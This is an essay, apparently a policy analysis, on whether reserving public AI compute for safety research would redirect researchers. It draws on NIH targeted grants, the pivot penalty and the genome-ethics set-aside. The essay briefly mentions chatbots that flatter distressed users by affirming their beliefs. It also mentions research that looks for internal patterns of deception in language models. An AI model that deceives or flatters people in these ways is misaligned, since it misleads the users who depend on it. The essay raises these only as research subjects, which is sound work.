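# Can Public Research Infrastructure Steer AI Toward Safety Research?

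## What it means to steer research, and how to tell whether it worked

Public research infrastructure is equipment, and its support staff, that a government pays for or organises and many researchers share. Telescopes and particle accelerators are familiar examples. In artificial intelligence (AI), the equipment is mostly computers, along with datasets and pre-trained models. AI experiments need compute, the processing power used to train, run or study a model. Researchers often measure compute in GPU-hours, each equal to one specialised chip running for one hour.

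Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership is only a rough guide to who can do research, because the same chips also serve paying customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But a university group without its own cluster also has to rent compute or apply for access to someone else's.

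Governments have started building computing facilities for such groups. UKRI, the UK's national research funder, offers time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 chips, through its *AIRR compute opportunity*. The United States launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024. No such facility can serve everyone who asks, so someone has to choose who gets access. In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, Cary urged NAIRR's planners to support research into the safety, security, privacy and equity of AI systems. A forum post, *What Research Commons Can Learn from UBI*, discusses a pool of free compute, datasets and models only for AI safety researchers.

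Steering research means causing people to work on something they would otherwise have left alone. It is hard to tell whether reserving compute does this, because a public cluster could fill up with safety projects even if the researchers had already planned the same experiments and just found a cheaper place to run them.

### Which research counts as safety research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, for example by training a model to the same exam score with half the chips. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to find out whether they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, describes the aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

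Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to build or modify a system so that it has the behaviour, goals and values its makers intend. For example, some chatbots affirm whatever a distressed user believes, and alignment work includes training them not to. Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a model. This is hard because, as Toner and Acharya (2022) point out in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, anyone can look inside a model, but what they find is rows upon rows of numbers. An interpretability researcher might look for the internal pattern that accompanies deception in a language model, alter it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do. For example, researchers might give a model break-in exercises on a practice network to learn how much it would help an attacker.

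Researchers disagree about what counts as safety research, partly because safety and capability are hard to separate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, observe that a more capable system causes fewer random accidents but can do more harm in malicious hands. Training a system towards human preferences also tends to make it more capable, since people prefer a clever assistant. Those who want alignment to count as a separate subject answer that a system's abilities are distinct from how readily people can direct it, and that those abilities may carry over to a new situation while its intended goal does not. Sceptics reply that much alignment work is in practice product development, because it teaches models to summarise and write code the way business customers like.

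Ren and colleagues relied on measurements instead of either argument. They gave each of a few dozen chat models a general ability score, then checked how closely that score tracked the model's results on safety tests. Where the two rise together, a developer can present a bigger model as a safety advance, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". One standard test of alignment with human preferences had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the ability tests themselves. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had proposed judging a method by its side effects, for instance by checking whether it also raises accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. That seems sensible, but a funder reading a proposal can see only its purpose, because the side effects appear later.

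Many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls that assumption largely untested. Methods for overseeing very capable systems may not make AI safer either, because developers could use them to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Toner and Acharya include research on how a few small stickers can make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They count it as robustness research, one of their three areas of AI safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reserves "safety" for work on highly capable systems and would classify the sticker research as reliability. Silva also classifies most research on social bias in language models as ethics, and acknowledges that these definitions are the main design decision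 in the study. Anyone who reserves compute for safety research has to make the same decision, and applicants will notice what the definition excludes.

### Three levers

A government that wants more work on a subject can pay for it directly. In a targeted call, only proposals on the funder's chosen subject compete. A set-aside reserves a share of a larger budget for one kind of work. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) describes how the US National Institutes of Health mostly lets scientists propose their own topics but issues targeted calls in areas it thinks are neglected. Money affects the choice of subject mainly through the switching cost, which is what a researcher loses in time, skill and output by moving. A grant can cover salaries through the slow first years after a move. It can also pay a doctoral student who has no old subject to give up, so the field gains people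 without anyone having to switch. Hiring committees also take a named programme as a sign that the subject is respectable.

Free access to a general facility, by contrast, makes every compute-intensive project cheaper and leaves the choice of subject to the applicant. Some experiments become feasible, and researchers at poorer institutions can take part. Whether safety research benefits depends on what those researchers already wanted to do. NAIRR is a facility of this kind. The OECD (2026) lists advancing AI interpretability, security and trust as one of NAIRR's four goals, alongside speeding up discovery, training a workforce and widening access, which gives applicants only a weak signal about what to study.

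A dedicated allocation reserves part of a shared facility's compute for projects on a named subject, such as AI safety. This lowers the relative price of safety experiments, because researchers can run them for free but must still pay the market rate or wait in a queue to run capabilities experiments. If the reserved block is large, it can also make possible safety experiments that no university could otherwise attempt, and attract newcomers who choose their topics based on where compute is available. Winning a large block of scarce compute time also carries some prestige.

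Isambard-AI already combines general access with allocation by subject. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a general route offering up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, and another offering 50,000 to 1,400,000 GPU-hours for projects in priority areas such as fusion, materials science and medical research. Spread over a year, the upper figure would keep about 160 chips, or 3% of the machine, running continuously. An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), favoured fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery and defence. Neither call names AI safety as a priority.

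Offering compute alone has limited power to steer research. UKRI attaches no money to the larger route, so applicants must already have people to do the work. A group with access to other machines could run its safety project on the free one and use the compute it saves for capabilities research. A restriction to safety research would also be hard to enforce. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capabilities research is harder.

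All of these routes are hypotheses about why people change what they work on. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* notes that less is known about why researchers change direction than about the fact that they do.

### The safety share

If the worry is that capabilities are outrunning safety, counting safety projects will mislead. The useful quantity is the safety share,

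s = S / (S + C),

where S is the amount of safety research and C is all other AI research. C is wider than capabilities research: it takes in medical applications, for example, and on Silva's definitions most work on fairness.

If a hypothetical field publishes 100 safety papers and 1,900 others in one year, safety's share is 5%. If it later publishes 200 safety papers and 4,800 others in a year, the number of safety papers has doubled, but their share has fallen to 4%. The share rises only when the number of safety papers grows by a larger percentage than the number of other papers, which is why Silva reports shares of all accepted papers as well as counts.

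The choice of unit matters as much as the formula, because measuring S and C in papers, people, money or compute can give different answers. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 to alignment, over four years, and that Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. We can't tell which is the larger commitment without converting one unit into the other. Gan's model starts from a hypothetical laboratory that puts 5% of its compute into safety research, 50% into capabilities and 45% into serving customers. Safety research therefore gets 5% of the laboratory's total compute but about 9% of the compute it spends on research.

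Suppose a dedicated allocation opens in the field of 2,000 papers and supports 40 safety papers. Its effect depends on what the researchers would have done without it.

| What lies behind the 40 papers | Safety papers recorded | Other AI papers recorded | Recorded share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers to AI wrote all of them | 140 | 1,900 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Authors would have written 20 of them anyway | 120 | 1,900 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
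| Authors gave up 40 other safety papers | 100 | 1,900 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Authors gave up 40 capabilities papers | 140 | 1,860 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Authors renamed 40 capabilities papers | 140 | 1,860 | 7.0% | 5.0% |

Additionality is the part of the supported work that would not have happened without the support. All of the work is additional if newcomers write all the papers, but only half is if 20 of the papers would have been written anyway. UKRI asks applicants to describe opportunities "that would not be possible without access", though applicants have every reason to claim that such opportunities exist. Displacement is the loss of other work when people or resources move to the favoured subject. It cancels the gain in safety work if the authors move from other safety topics, and makes the rise in safety's share of research slightly larger if they move from capabilities.

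Relabelling means describing existing work in the funder's preferred words without changing the work. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes scientists who tailor their applications to the criteria and sometimes overdo it. The last two rows of the table have identical records, so counting papers cannot distinguish the complete success from the complete failure.

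If a general facility gives everyone free access, and this leads to the same 40 additional safety papers and 1,000 additional papers on everything else, the safety share drops to 4.6%.

### How researchers infer cause

The simplest method compares a field before and after a programme. Azoulay and Li report that the National Institutes of Health set up a review panel for genetics in 1958, and that applications in the area grew about tenfold over the next 20 years. The panel may well have helped, but genetics was an exciting subject in those decades anyway, and the comparison cannot separate the two influences.

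A difference-in-differences comparison adds a group that the programme did not touch. Say that at universities with a dedicated allocation the safety share of AI papers goes from 5% to 9%, while at similar universities without one it goes from 4% to 7%. The change in the first group is four percentage points and in the second three, so the estimated effect is

(9 − 5) − (7 − 4) = 1 percentage point.

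Researchers using a before-and-after comparison would have credited the programme with all four. Comparing the two groups assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the allocation. Researchers usually check this assumption against earlier years, since a university that applies for safety compute may already have been hiring safety researchers.

Choosing applicants at random removes most of that worry, because winners and losers then differ only by luck. UKRI's reviewers sort applications into tiers, and partial randomisation can then decide which of the good ones receive compute time. Tracking both winners and losers would show what the compute made possible, but it would show less about steering, since everyone in the draw had already chosen a subject on the list. Azoulay and Li also complain that funders seldom collect outcomes for the applicants they turn down.

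When support wasn't assigned at random, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some people and not for others. A supercomputer that opens a year late in one region would qualify if the delay had nothing to do with the research there. Funding cut-offs allow a similar comparison, because applicants just above and just below the line are nearly alike, but only those above it receive the grant.

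Even a clean comparison of individual researchers can mislead about how funding affects their field. If two applicants have the same idea and the funded one publishes first, the grant looks decisive for that person, but the field got the result only a few months sooner. Azoulay and Li suggest comparing whole fields instead, such as clinical trials in diabetes with trials in similar diseases. For AI safety, the comparison might be another branch of machine learning that needs a lot of compute but received no allocation.

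All of this requires a measure of subject. Text similarity is a common one. A program turns each document into a list of numbers, in the crudest version by counting words, and calculates how nearly two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

For word counts, the result ranges from 0, when two texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose a call for proposals uses the words "alignment", "training" and "image" 3, 1 and 0 times. A researcher's old paper uses them 0, 2 and 3 times and scores 0.18 against the call. The same researcher's new paper uses them 2, 2 and 0 times and scores 0.89, which looks like a move towards the funder's subject.

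The measure relies on words, so it can misclassify papers. A paper about aligning medical scans that uses "alignment" three times and "image" three times scores 0.67 but has nothing to do with safety. Silva used a language model to classify papers for this reason. Toner and Acharya used keywords only to find candidate groups of papers that cite one another, then read titles and abstracts to filter them. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, sorts publications into fine-grained topics and compares those from before and after an award, for both targeted and untargeted programmes. Better tools help with ambiguous vocabulary, but they help less with relabelling, where an author has deliberately chosen words that match.

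### What a demonstration of steering would need

To show that reserved compute had steered researchers towards safety, an evaluator would have to start with several years of publications from before the awards, covering both researchers who later won compute time and comparable researchers who did not. If the two groups had followed similar trends before the awards, the winners would then have to shift towards safety more than the others did. The shift would have to appear in what the researchers trained, tested and measured, because a change only in titles and abstracts could be relabelling. The evaluator would also need to know what work the winners stopped doing.

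Reserving compute for safety research would also have to be what caused the shift. Thelwall, Simrick and colleagues (2023), in *What is research funding, how does it influence research*, warn that the many overlapping sources of support make the effects of any one of them hard to evaluate, and a researcher who wins safety compute may well hold a safety grant too. A fair test would give a second group the same number of GPU-hours with no condition on subject. If both groups moved equally towards safety, the compute made the difference rather than the condition. It would help to check again some years after the allocation ended, since researchers who go back to their old topics were redirected only temporarily.

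Finally, steering the field as a whole would mean raising safety's share of AI research above the level it would have reached without the programme, and safety research has been growing for other reasons. A modest programme could move every award winner towards safety research and still change the field's share too little to detect.

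## Studies of targeted grants: how much money it takes to move a scientist

Much of the evidence on what it costs to change a scientist's subject comes from one funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH records to study how scientists respond to targeted calls, and found that even a small change of direction takes a lot of money. Researchers prefer projects close to their earlier work. To make a typical scientist as willing to take on a project of average closeness as one that is a single standard deviation closer, expected funding would have to rise about fourfold. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. In a bell curve, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of it.)

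Yet NIH's calls for research on specific subjects do attract applicants, and Myers found in a 2017 doctoral dissertation that they increase research on those subjects by about 10%. A funder can apparently get more work on a subject without persuading many scientists to change subjects.

### Measuring how far a scientist would have to move

NIH convenes a separate review panel for each call for proposals on a set topic, such as new technologies to study the human microbiome (the microbes that live in and on people). Scientists who propose their own topics apply to an open competition instead.

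To measure how close a call was to a scientist's earlier work, Myers compared its text with the scientist's publications, using an algorithm developed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. It resembles the cosine similarity described earlier but gives more weight to rare topics. The score for two documents a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) / √f(j).

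The sum runs over all topics j. The term f(j) is the topic's frequency across the whole literature, and λ(j, x) depends on how often the topic appears in document x. Suppose two abstracts share the topic "cells", with a frequency of 0.1, and the topic "Zika virus", with a frequency of 0.001, and that λ is always 1. Sharing "cells" adds 10 to the score, and sharing "Zika virus" adds 1,000. The score therefore rates two virologists as close almost entirely because they both study Zika.

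Myers illustrates the size of a standard deviation with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project for the team would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer to its last one would be a trial of a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. The fourfold price is for a difference of this size, in which the virus changes but the animal and the general approach stay the same. For an economist who has written about scale in drug discovery, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between studying the advantages of size in pharmaceutical research and studying experience and alliances in the same industry.

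Myers inferred what scientists would accept from who applied, rather than by asking them. The data pair each scientist with each call, and roughly one in 1,800 of the 20 million or so pairs produced an application. Myers estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with the similarity between the scientist's work and the call. Dividing one effect by the other shows how much more money it takes to offset a given drop in similarity.

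Competition complicates this, because a generous call attracts more applicants and so lowers everyone's odds. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions to get the number of rivals a scientist would expect, and ran the estimate again with that number included. In one version of the model, a million scientist-call pairs would produce about 550 applications on average. Raising similarity by one standard deviation adds about 1,750. Raising the call's budget by one standard deviation adds about 410, and a similar rise in expected competition more than cancels that gain. The budget would have to go up by more than four standard deviations to make up for one standard deviation of similarity. (These are standard deviations of budgets across calls, so this is a different quantity from the fourfold rise in funding.)

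The money in a call may compensate scientists for more than the distance they have to move. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have avoided those subjects because they looked unpromising, in which case part of the money compensates for that. Congress has the opposite effect, since it tends to ask for research on diseases with active lobby groups, where the scientific opportunities are often better too.

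### Why the estimates differ

The fourfold figure already appeared in a 2018 draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018). The draft also gave the price of moving a scientist as an extra $1 million per year. The dissertation had put it at about $1.6 million in expected grant value, which is a grant's size multiplied by the chance of winning it.

These numbers are in different units, which could explain most of the apparent gap between them, though it doesn't prove the versions agree. In one of Myers's samples, the average award paid about $400,000 in its first year, so quadrupling it would add $1.2 million, close to the draft's figure. Over its whole life the average award was worth $1.9 million, and quadrupling that would add $5.7 million. The expected value of that larger increase depends on the chance of winning. *How Do We Redirect Scientific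 Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), a summary of the draft, gives a one-in-five chance of winning a call, which would make the expected value about $1.1 million. In one of Myers's later samples, 47% of applicants to calls won, which would make it $2.7 million. The dissertation's figure falls between the two.

Myers's conclusion about calls also changed. In the draft, Myers concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal, but in the article, that more productive applicants may more than make up for the extra cost of calls.

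### Why calls work when scientists barely move

NIH gets scientists to answer its calls for much less than these prices imply. Awards from calls were only about 8% larger than awards from the open competition in the same research area and year. Among awards to the same scientist, those from calls were worth about 12% more over the life of the grant. A premium that small won't persuade many scientists to shift their research by a standard deviation, so most applicants must already work on something close to the call's topic.

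According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, being in the top 1% of similarity to a call affected a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Suppose 10,000 scientists could answer a call for proposals, and the 100 whose work is closest to its subject already publish on it occasionally. The funder gives grants to ten of those 100, and each hires two junior researchers. Output on the subject rises, although none of the ten has changed direction. A call can therefore increase research on a subject even when the estimates for individual scientists show little change in direction.

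The dissertation estimated the aggregate effect by comparing subjects named in calls with subjects that were not, using a difference-in-differences design and data on about 900 calls and 80,000 scientists. Research on the targeted subjects rose by about 10% relative to the others, and targeted grants produced almost twice as many publications per dollar.

The 10% could be too high. If some scientists dropped work on an untargeted subject to answer a call, the comparison subjects shrank as the targeted ones grew, so the gap between them counts the same move twice. Scientists may also have relabelled existing work to fit a call. Myers sorted research by subject using the index of the US National Library of Medicine, whose software makes mistakes. It gave the microbiome call sensible terms such as "Metagenomics" and "Biofilms", but also "Goals" and "Bias". For the abstract of *The Elasticity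 of Science*, it chose a term for the way materials stretch. Myers restricted the analysis to scientific categories, which removes some of these errors but doesn't catch relabelling.

The people who applied to calls do seem to have been unusually productive. Before applying, they had published almost exactly as much as applicants to the open competition, about 17 papers each as first or last author, but afterwards they published 10.3 papers on average against 9.0. About 20% of them were new investigators, compared with 26% of open applicants. These simple averages include unsuccessful applicants, so they don't isolate the effect of the money. Myers estimated that effect from differences in how close applicants came to being funded, and found that winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of the journals people published in by about 7%. Calls therefore didn't appear to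 lead to worse science, as they might have if they had drawn scientists into work they weren't equipped to do.

Calls may also work by changing who reviews proposals. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, described calls as a way to support risky research that might do badly in ordinary review. A computing facility could copy this cheaply by having people who know safety research judge safety proposals. Calls may also lead to work they don't fund, since scientists who are turned down can revise their proposals and enter the open competition. NIH's data don't link the two applications, so Myers could not track this.

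Targeted grants may redirect many scientists only temporarily. According to Dinerstein, many winners in the 2018 draft returned to their main interests when the award ended, and Myers thought lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments". This is one argument for a permanent set-aside over a single call for proposals.

### What larger and longer grants change

Records of real grants mix the effect of money on researchers with differences in which researchers seek it. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the two with a survey of research-active professors at 150 large US institutions. They asked each professor to imagine an unexpected grant that could be spent on any research project, and varied its size and length at random. Respondents chose from five options for how the grant would change their work, including taking on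 riskier projects, working faster, moving to less related projects and expanding ongoing ones.

Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30%, which Myers and Tham consider a realistic range, changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made people more likely to expand what they were already doing, while smaller grants made them more likely to choose projects less related to their current work. This last result is some evidence against the idea that a large block of unrestricted compute would make researchers more adventurous.

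In a second exercise, Myers and Tham estimated how much money researchers would give up for more time. They modelled the value of a grant of A dollars over D years as proportional to

A^0.8 × D^0.2,

so that a 1% increase in money is worth four times as much as a 1% increase in time. On average, researchers would give up about $50,000 for an extra year. The amount depends on the grant. At the median, which is $300,000 over three years, the formula implies that a researcher would accept about $279,000 over four years, and so would pay only $21,000 for the fourth.

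Researchers' preferences varied. For example, those whose work needs a lot of capital cared more about money relative to time. A funder that switches to longer, smaller grants will therefore get different applicants, and Myers and Tham conclude that this is likely to matter more than any change in what the winners do. The same should hold for compute, where a short allocation of many GPU-hours will appeal to people who already have a large experiment planned.

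Myers and Tham asked about hypothetical grants with no restriction on subject, so they didn't test targeting itself. People may also be bad at predicting what they would do with a windfall, although respondents did report their current salaries accurately where public records allowed a check. Real grants have sometimes coincided with bigger changes. Myers and Tham describe a 2011 comparison, led by Azoulay, of leading biomedical scientists funded either by NIH or by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder. The institute's scientists were more likely to change direction, but its grants were larger and longer and had fewer conditions, so it is hard to tell which of these made the difference.

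### The pivot penalty

Researchers who change subject may also lose some of their influence. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured this loss across millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited in earlier work. Their measure of the move is

pivot = 1 − cosine similarity,

so a higher number means a bigger move. Papers with the smallest pivots were about half again as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited in their field and year. Papers with the largest pivots were less than half as likely.

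People often change subject because their old one is going badly, which could produce this pattern even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen. Some researchers had been building on papers that journals later retracted, and those who moved away had a penalty on their next work. Others moved into COVID-19 research because of the pandemic. COVID papers attracted many citations, but authors whose earlier work was far from the subject did worse than authors with closely related expertise. The penalty also appeared among researchers with funding, and it has grown over the past five decades.

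The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praised the data but listed other possible explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish. Timing could matter a lot, because a newcomer's paper may take longer to attract attention. Citations are also a poor measure of what a funder gains, since an ordinary paper on a badly neglected subject may be worth more than a highly cited paper on a crowded one. But the researcher still loses citations, which hiring committees consider.

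Changing subject puts people at a disadvantage even before they have a research record. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who moved an average distance from their previous discipline lowered their chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5% of the 15% baseline. Having a recommender in the new field seemed to reduce the estimated penalty per unit of distance from 0.035 to 0.009, although the difference wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure.

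### Steering by withdrawing money

A funder can also steer research by refusing to fund some of it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. The money could go only to work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the federal government had paid for, including equipment. Some laboratories set up duplicate facilities as a result.

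Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the restriction's effect by using citations to the field's founding papers as a sign of who was building on them. They compared American scientists with scientists abroad, and stem-cell research with biology that the rule did not affect. American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40% below the level they would have expected without the restriction.

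Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered, mostly thanks to scientists at elite institutions and those with partners abroad. Elite institutions presumably found it easier to raise other money, and a foreign partner could do work that a federal grant would not cover.

The 35 to 40% drop does not imply that a subsidy would raise research by as much. A scientist put off a subject can carry on with existing work, whereas one attracted to it has to bear the switching costs. The recovery is more useful for AI than the drop. A public cluster that turned away capabilities projects would mainly hold back researchers who had nowhere else to run them, while those with a company partner or their own cluster would carry on.

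### How far this carries over to AI

Myers's evidence comes from American medical research in the 2000s. In that setting, a scientist answers a call if the expected award, minus the cost of moving, is worth more than the best alternative:

pA − c > v,

where p is the chance of winning, A is the award, c is the switching cost and v is the value of the alternative. AI differs from medicine in both c and v.

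The cost c is probably lower for AI in some respects. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and a laboratory may need different ones for a new subject. AI researchers share most of their tools. Someone who trains language models to solve mathematics problems could use the same chips, much of the same code and perhaps the same models to study whether language models conceal their reasoning. A text-similarity score might rate the two projects as very different because their distinctive words differ, even though they require nearly the same skills. A move of one standard deviation could therefore cost less in AI than in virology.

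This also limits what free compute can do. A grant that buys a virologist new equipment removes part of the difficulty of switching subjects. AI researchers use the same equipment whatever the subject, so free compute lets them run the experiments, but they still have to learn a new literature, find collaborators and perhaps accept fewer citations for a while. Free compute would make more difference to switching if the safety experiments needed far more of it than the researchers' usual work.

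AI researchers have changed direction in large numbers before. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning. The field took off after 2012, when an image-recognition system called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals. Researchers who stuck most closely to their earlier work published more papers, but after the shift their papers had less impact, the reverse of the pivot penalty. Leading conferences had begun to favour deep learning, so expertise in older methods lost value quickly. Researchers who had already been successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to adapt.

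The finding is some evidence that switching can benefit AI researchers, but the analogy with safety is loose. Deep learning helped researchers do better at tasks they already cared about, such as recognising images. Moving into safety often means caring about a different result, such as whether a model is honest as well as accurate. The reward for moving depends on whether conferences and employers value that result. Bao and colleagues argue that publication venues tend to adapt to a new approach faster than funders do. If conferences already welcome safety papers, a targeted call may pay people for a move that was already becoming attractive.

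Shorter careers could make AI researchers easier or harder to move. Many are young and haven't spent 20 years building a reputation in one subject, so they have less to abandon. But they also have less protection if a move fails, and a doctoral student with three years of funding left can't easily spend one of them learning a new subject. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, an analysis of publication careers, found that the most productive scientists changed topics less than average during their first 12 years and more than average later on. Part of this may be reverse causation, since a young scientist whose project is failing has good reason to try another. But the pattern fits Myers and Tham's finding that only tenured professors became more willing to take risks when given longer grants.

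People who are still choosing a subject are probably easier to influence. If having a recommender in the new field does reduce the admissions penalty, a safety researcher who takes on students from physics or mainstream machine learning directly makes it easier for them to switch. Giving that supervisor compute would increase the amount of safety research without requiring any established scientist to change fields, but this approach depends on having enough supervisors.

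Competition from industry raises v. Suppose a researcher has a 25% chance of winning a $2 million award, an expected value of $500,000. If moving costs the equivalent of $300,000 and the best alternative is worth $150,000, the researcher applies. If a company's offer raises the alternative to $400,000, the award would have to exceed $2.8 million for the researcher to apply. These figures are invented, and treating a whole research grant as income exaggerates its personal value. A public compute allocation competes even less well, because the company may offer both compute and a salary.

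Industry also makes it harder to keep people in safety research after they have moved. Shared methods make it easy to switch between capabilities and safety in either direction, and safety researchers who leave take skills that a company's capabilities team can use. Some companies hire safety researchers too, so those who move to industry may stay in the subject. Still, low switching costs would reduce the money needed to redirect researchers but make it harder to keep them in safety. The NIH winners who went back to their old subjects suggest that keeping people is difficult even when switching is expensive.

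If AI researchers respond as NIH's applicants did, people already doing safety research will be the first to claim compute reserved for safety, followed by researchers in related areas who study robustness or try to explain what models are doing. Reserved compute could still increase safety research by letting these groups run larger experiments and take on more students. The more researchers there are in the related areas, the more safety research can grow before the funder has to pay people to change fields.

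## Programme histories: funds reserved for genome ethics and nanotechnology safety

Funds reserved within a large research programme can last for decades, unlike a targeted call. The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was the first US federal research programme to spend part of its budget studying its own effects on society. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated US research on very small structures since 2001, also funds research on risks, but lets each agency decide how much to spend. Both put this research inside the programme developing the technology, as a dedicated allocation on a public AI cluster would.

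### Five per cent for genome ethics

James Watson, the genome project's first director at NIH, announced the idea of reserving genome funds to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) at a press conference in October 1988. NIH began with 3% of its genome budget and reached 5% in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, had no such plan until Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, and it then spent a steady 3%. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for NIH.

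NIH spent $1.57 million on the programme in 1990. By the end of 1999 it had spent more than $58 million, and the Department of Energy had spent another $18.2 million. The department later closed its programme, but NIH's continued after the genome was finished. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives the NIH programme's 2023 budget as $23.53 million.

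Between 2018 and 2021, NIH's genome institute spent between 5.1% and 5.4% of its external research budget on the programme, just above the legal minimum. If the institute's leaders had wanted more of this research than Congress did, the share would probably have risen over 30 years. Instead it stayed close to the minimum, which suggests that much of the spending happened only because of the law.

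A drawback of a fixed percentage, however, is that funding for ethics grows only as fast as funding for genome science. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the programme's advisory group in 1996, called the 95-to-5 split absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" Similarly, reserving 5% of a public cluster for AI safety would fix safety's share of that cluster at 5% however large the cluster became. If researchers used less than 5% of AI compute for safety elsewhere, the reservation would raise the overall share only slightly.

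In its first years the programme mostly paid for conferences and for work by lawyers, philosophers and historians, on subjects such as genetic discrimination and the history of eugenics. It soon added research in clinics. In 1991 it issued a call for studies of screening people for the cystic fibrosis gene, funded seven of them, and had the investigators meet regularly to avoid duplicating one another's work. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe how this approach became the model for later calls, including one in 1994 on genetic tests for cancer risk. From 2004 the programme also funded centres that brought ethicists, lawyers and geneticists together. In 2020, 68% of its money went to projects proposed by researchers and 32% to projects initiated by the programme. It spent 18% of the total on training.

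### Whether the money created a field

According to Dolan and colleagues, little had been written about the social effects of new technologies before the programme began, apart from some narrow technology assessments and sociological studies. Researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books on genetics alone. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij note in *Adapt or perish?* (2014) that the set-aside suddenly made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. Other governments copied the set-aside. The Netherlands earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have reserved between 2% and 5%.

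The money probably helped to build a research community, but it took a long time. Some 25 years after the programme began, *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* described the subject as only "starting to emerge as a field in its own right". The training grants and regular meetings seem to have mattered as much as the research grants. Boyer and McEwen credit the meetings with teaching ethicists genetics and getting people from different disciplines used to working together. Compute alone would not provide this training or contact between disciplines.

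It is harder to say how many of these people would have done similar work anyway. Some were already bioethicists, and scholars worried from the start that the money would draw colleagues away from other pressing problems in medicine. If it did, part of the growth in genome ethics came from researchers leaving other work in medical ethics.

The type of grant also influenced what people studied. An advisory group that examined the programme's grants in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses, and suspected that the standard NIH project grant was partly responsible. That grant suits a laboratory planning experiments better than a philosopher writing a book. Reserved compute would favour experimental research even more strongly, because it is useless to anyone who doesn't run experiments.

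### Influence on genome science and policy

Critics have long accused the programme of changing very little. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson as saying of its value, "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the advisory group in the mid-1990s, reported a harsher remark, that Watson had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had by then resigned in protest, so she was not a neutral witness, but both quotations describe a programme meant to protect genome research from criticism. Other critics pointed out that its first list of research topics left out the obvious question of whether the genome project deserved so much money.

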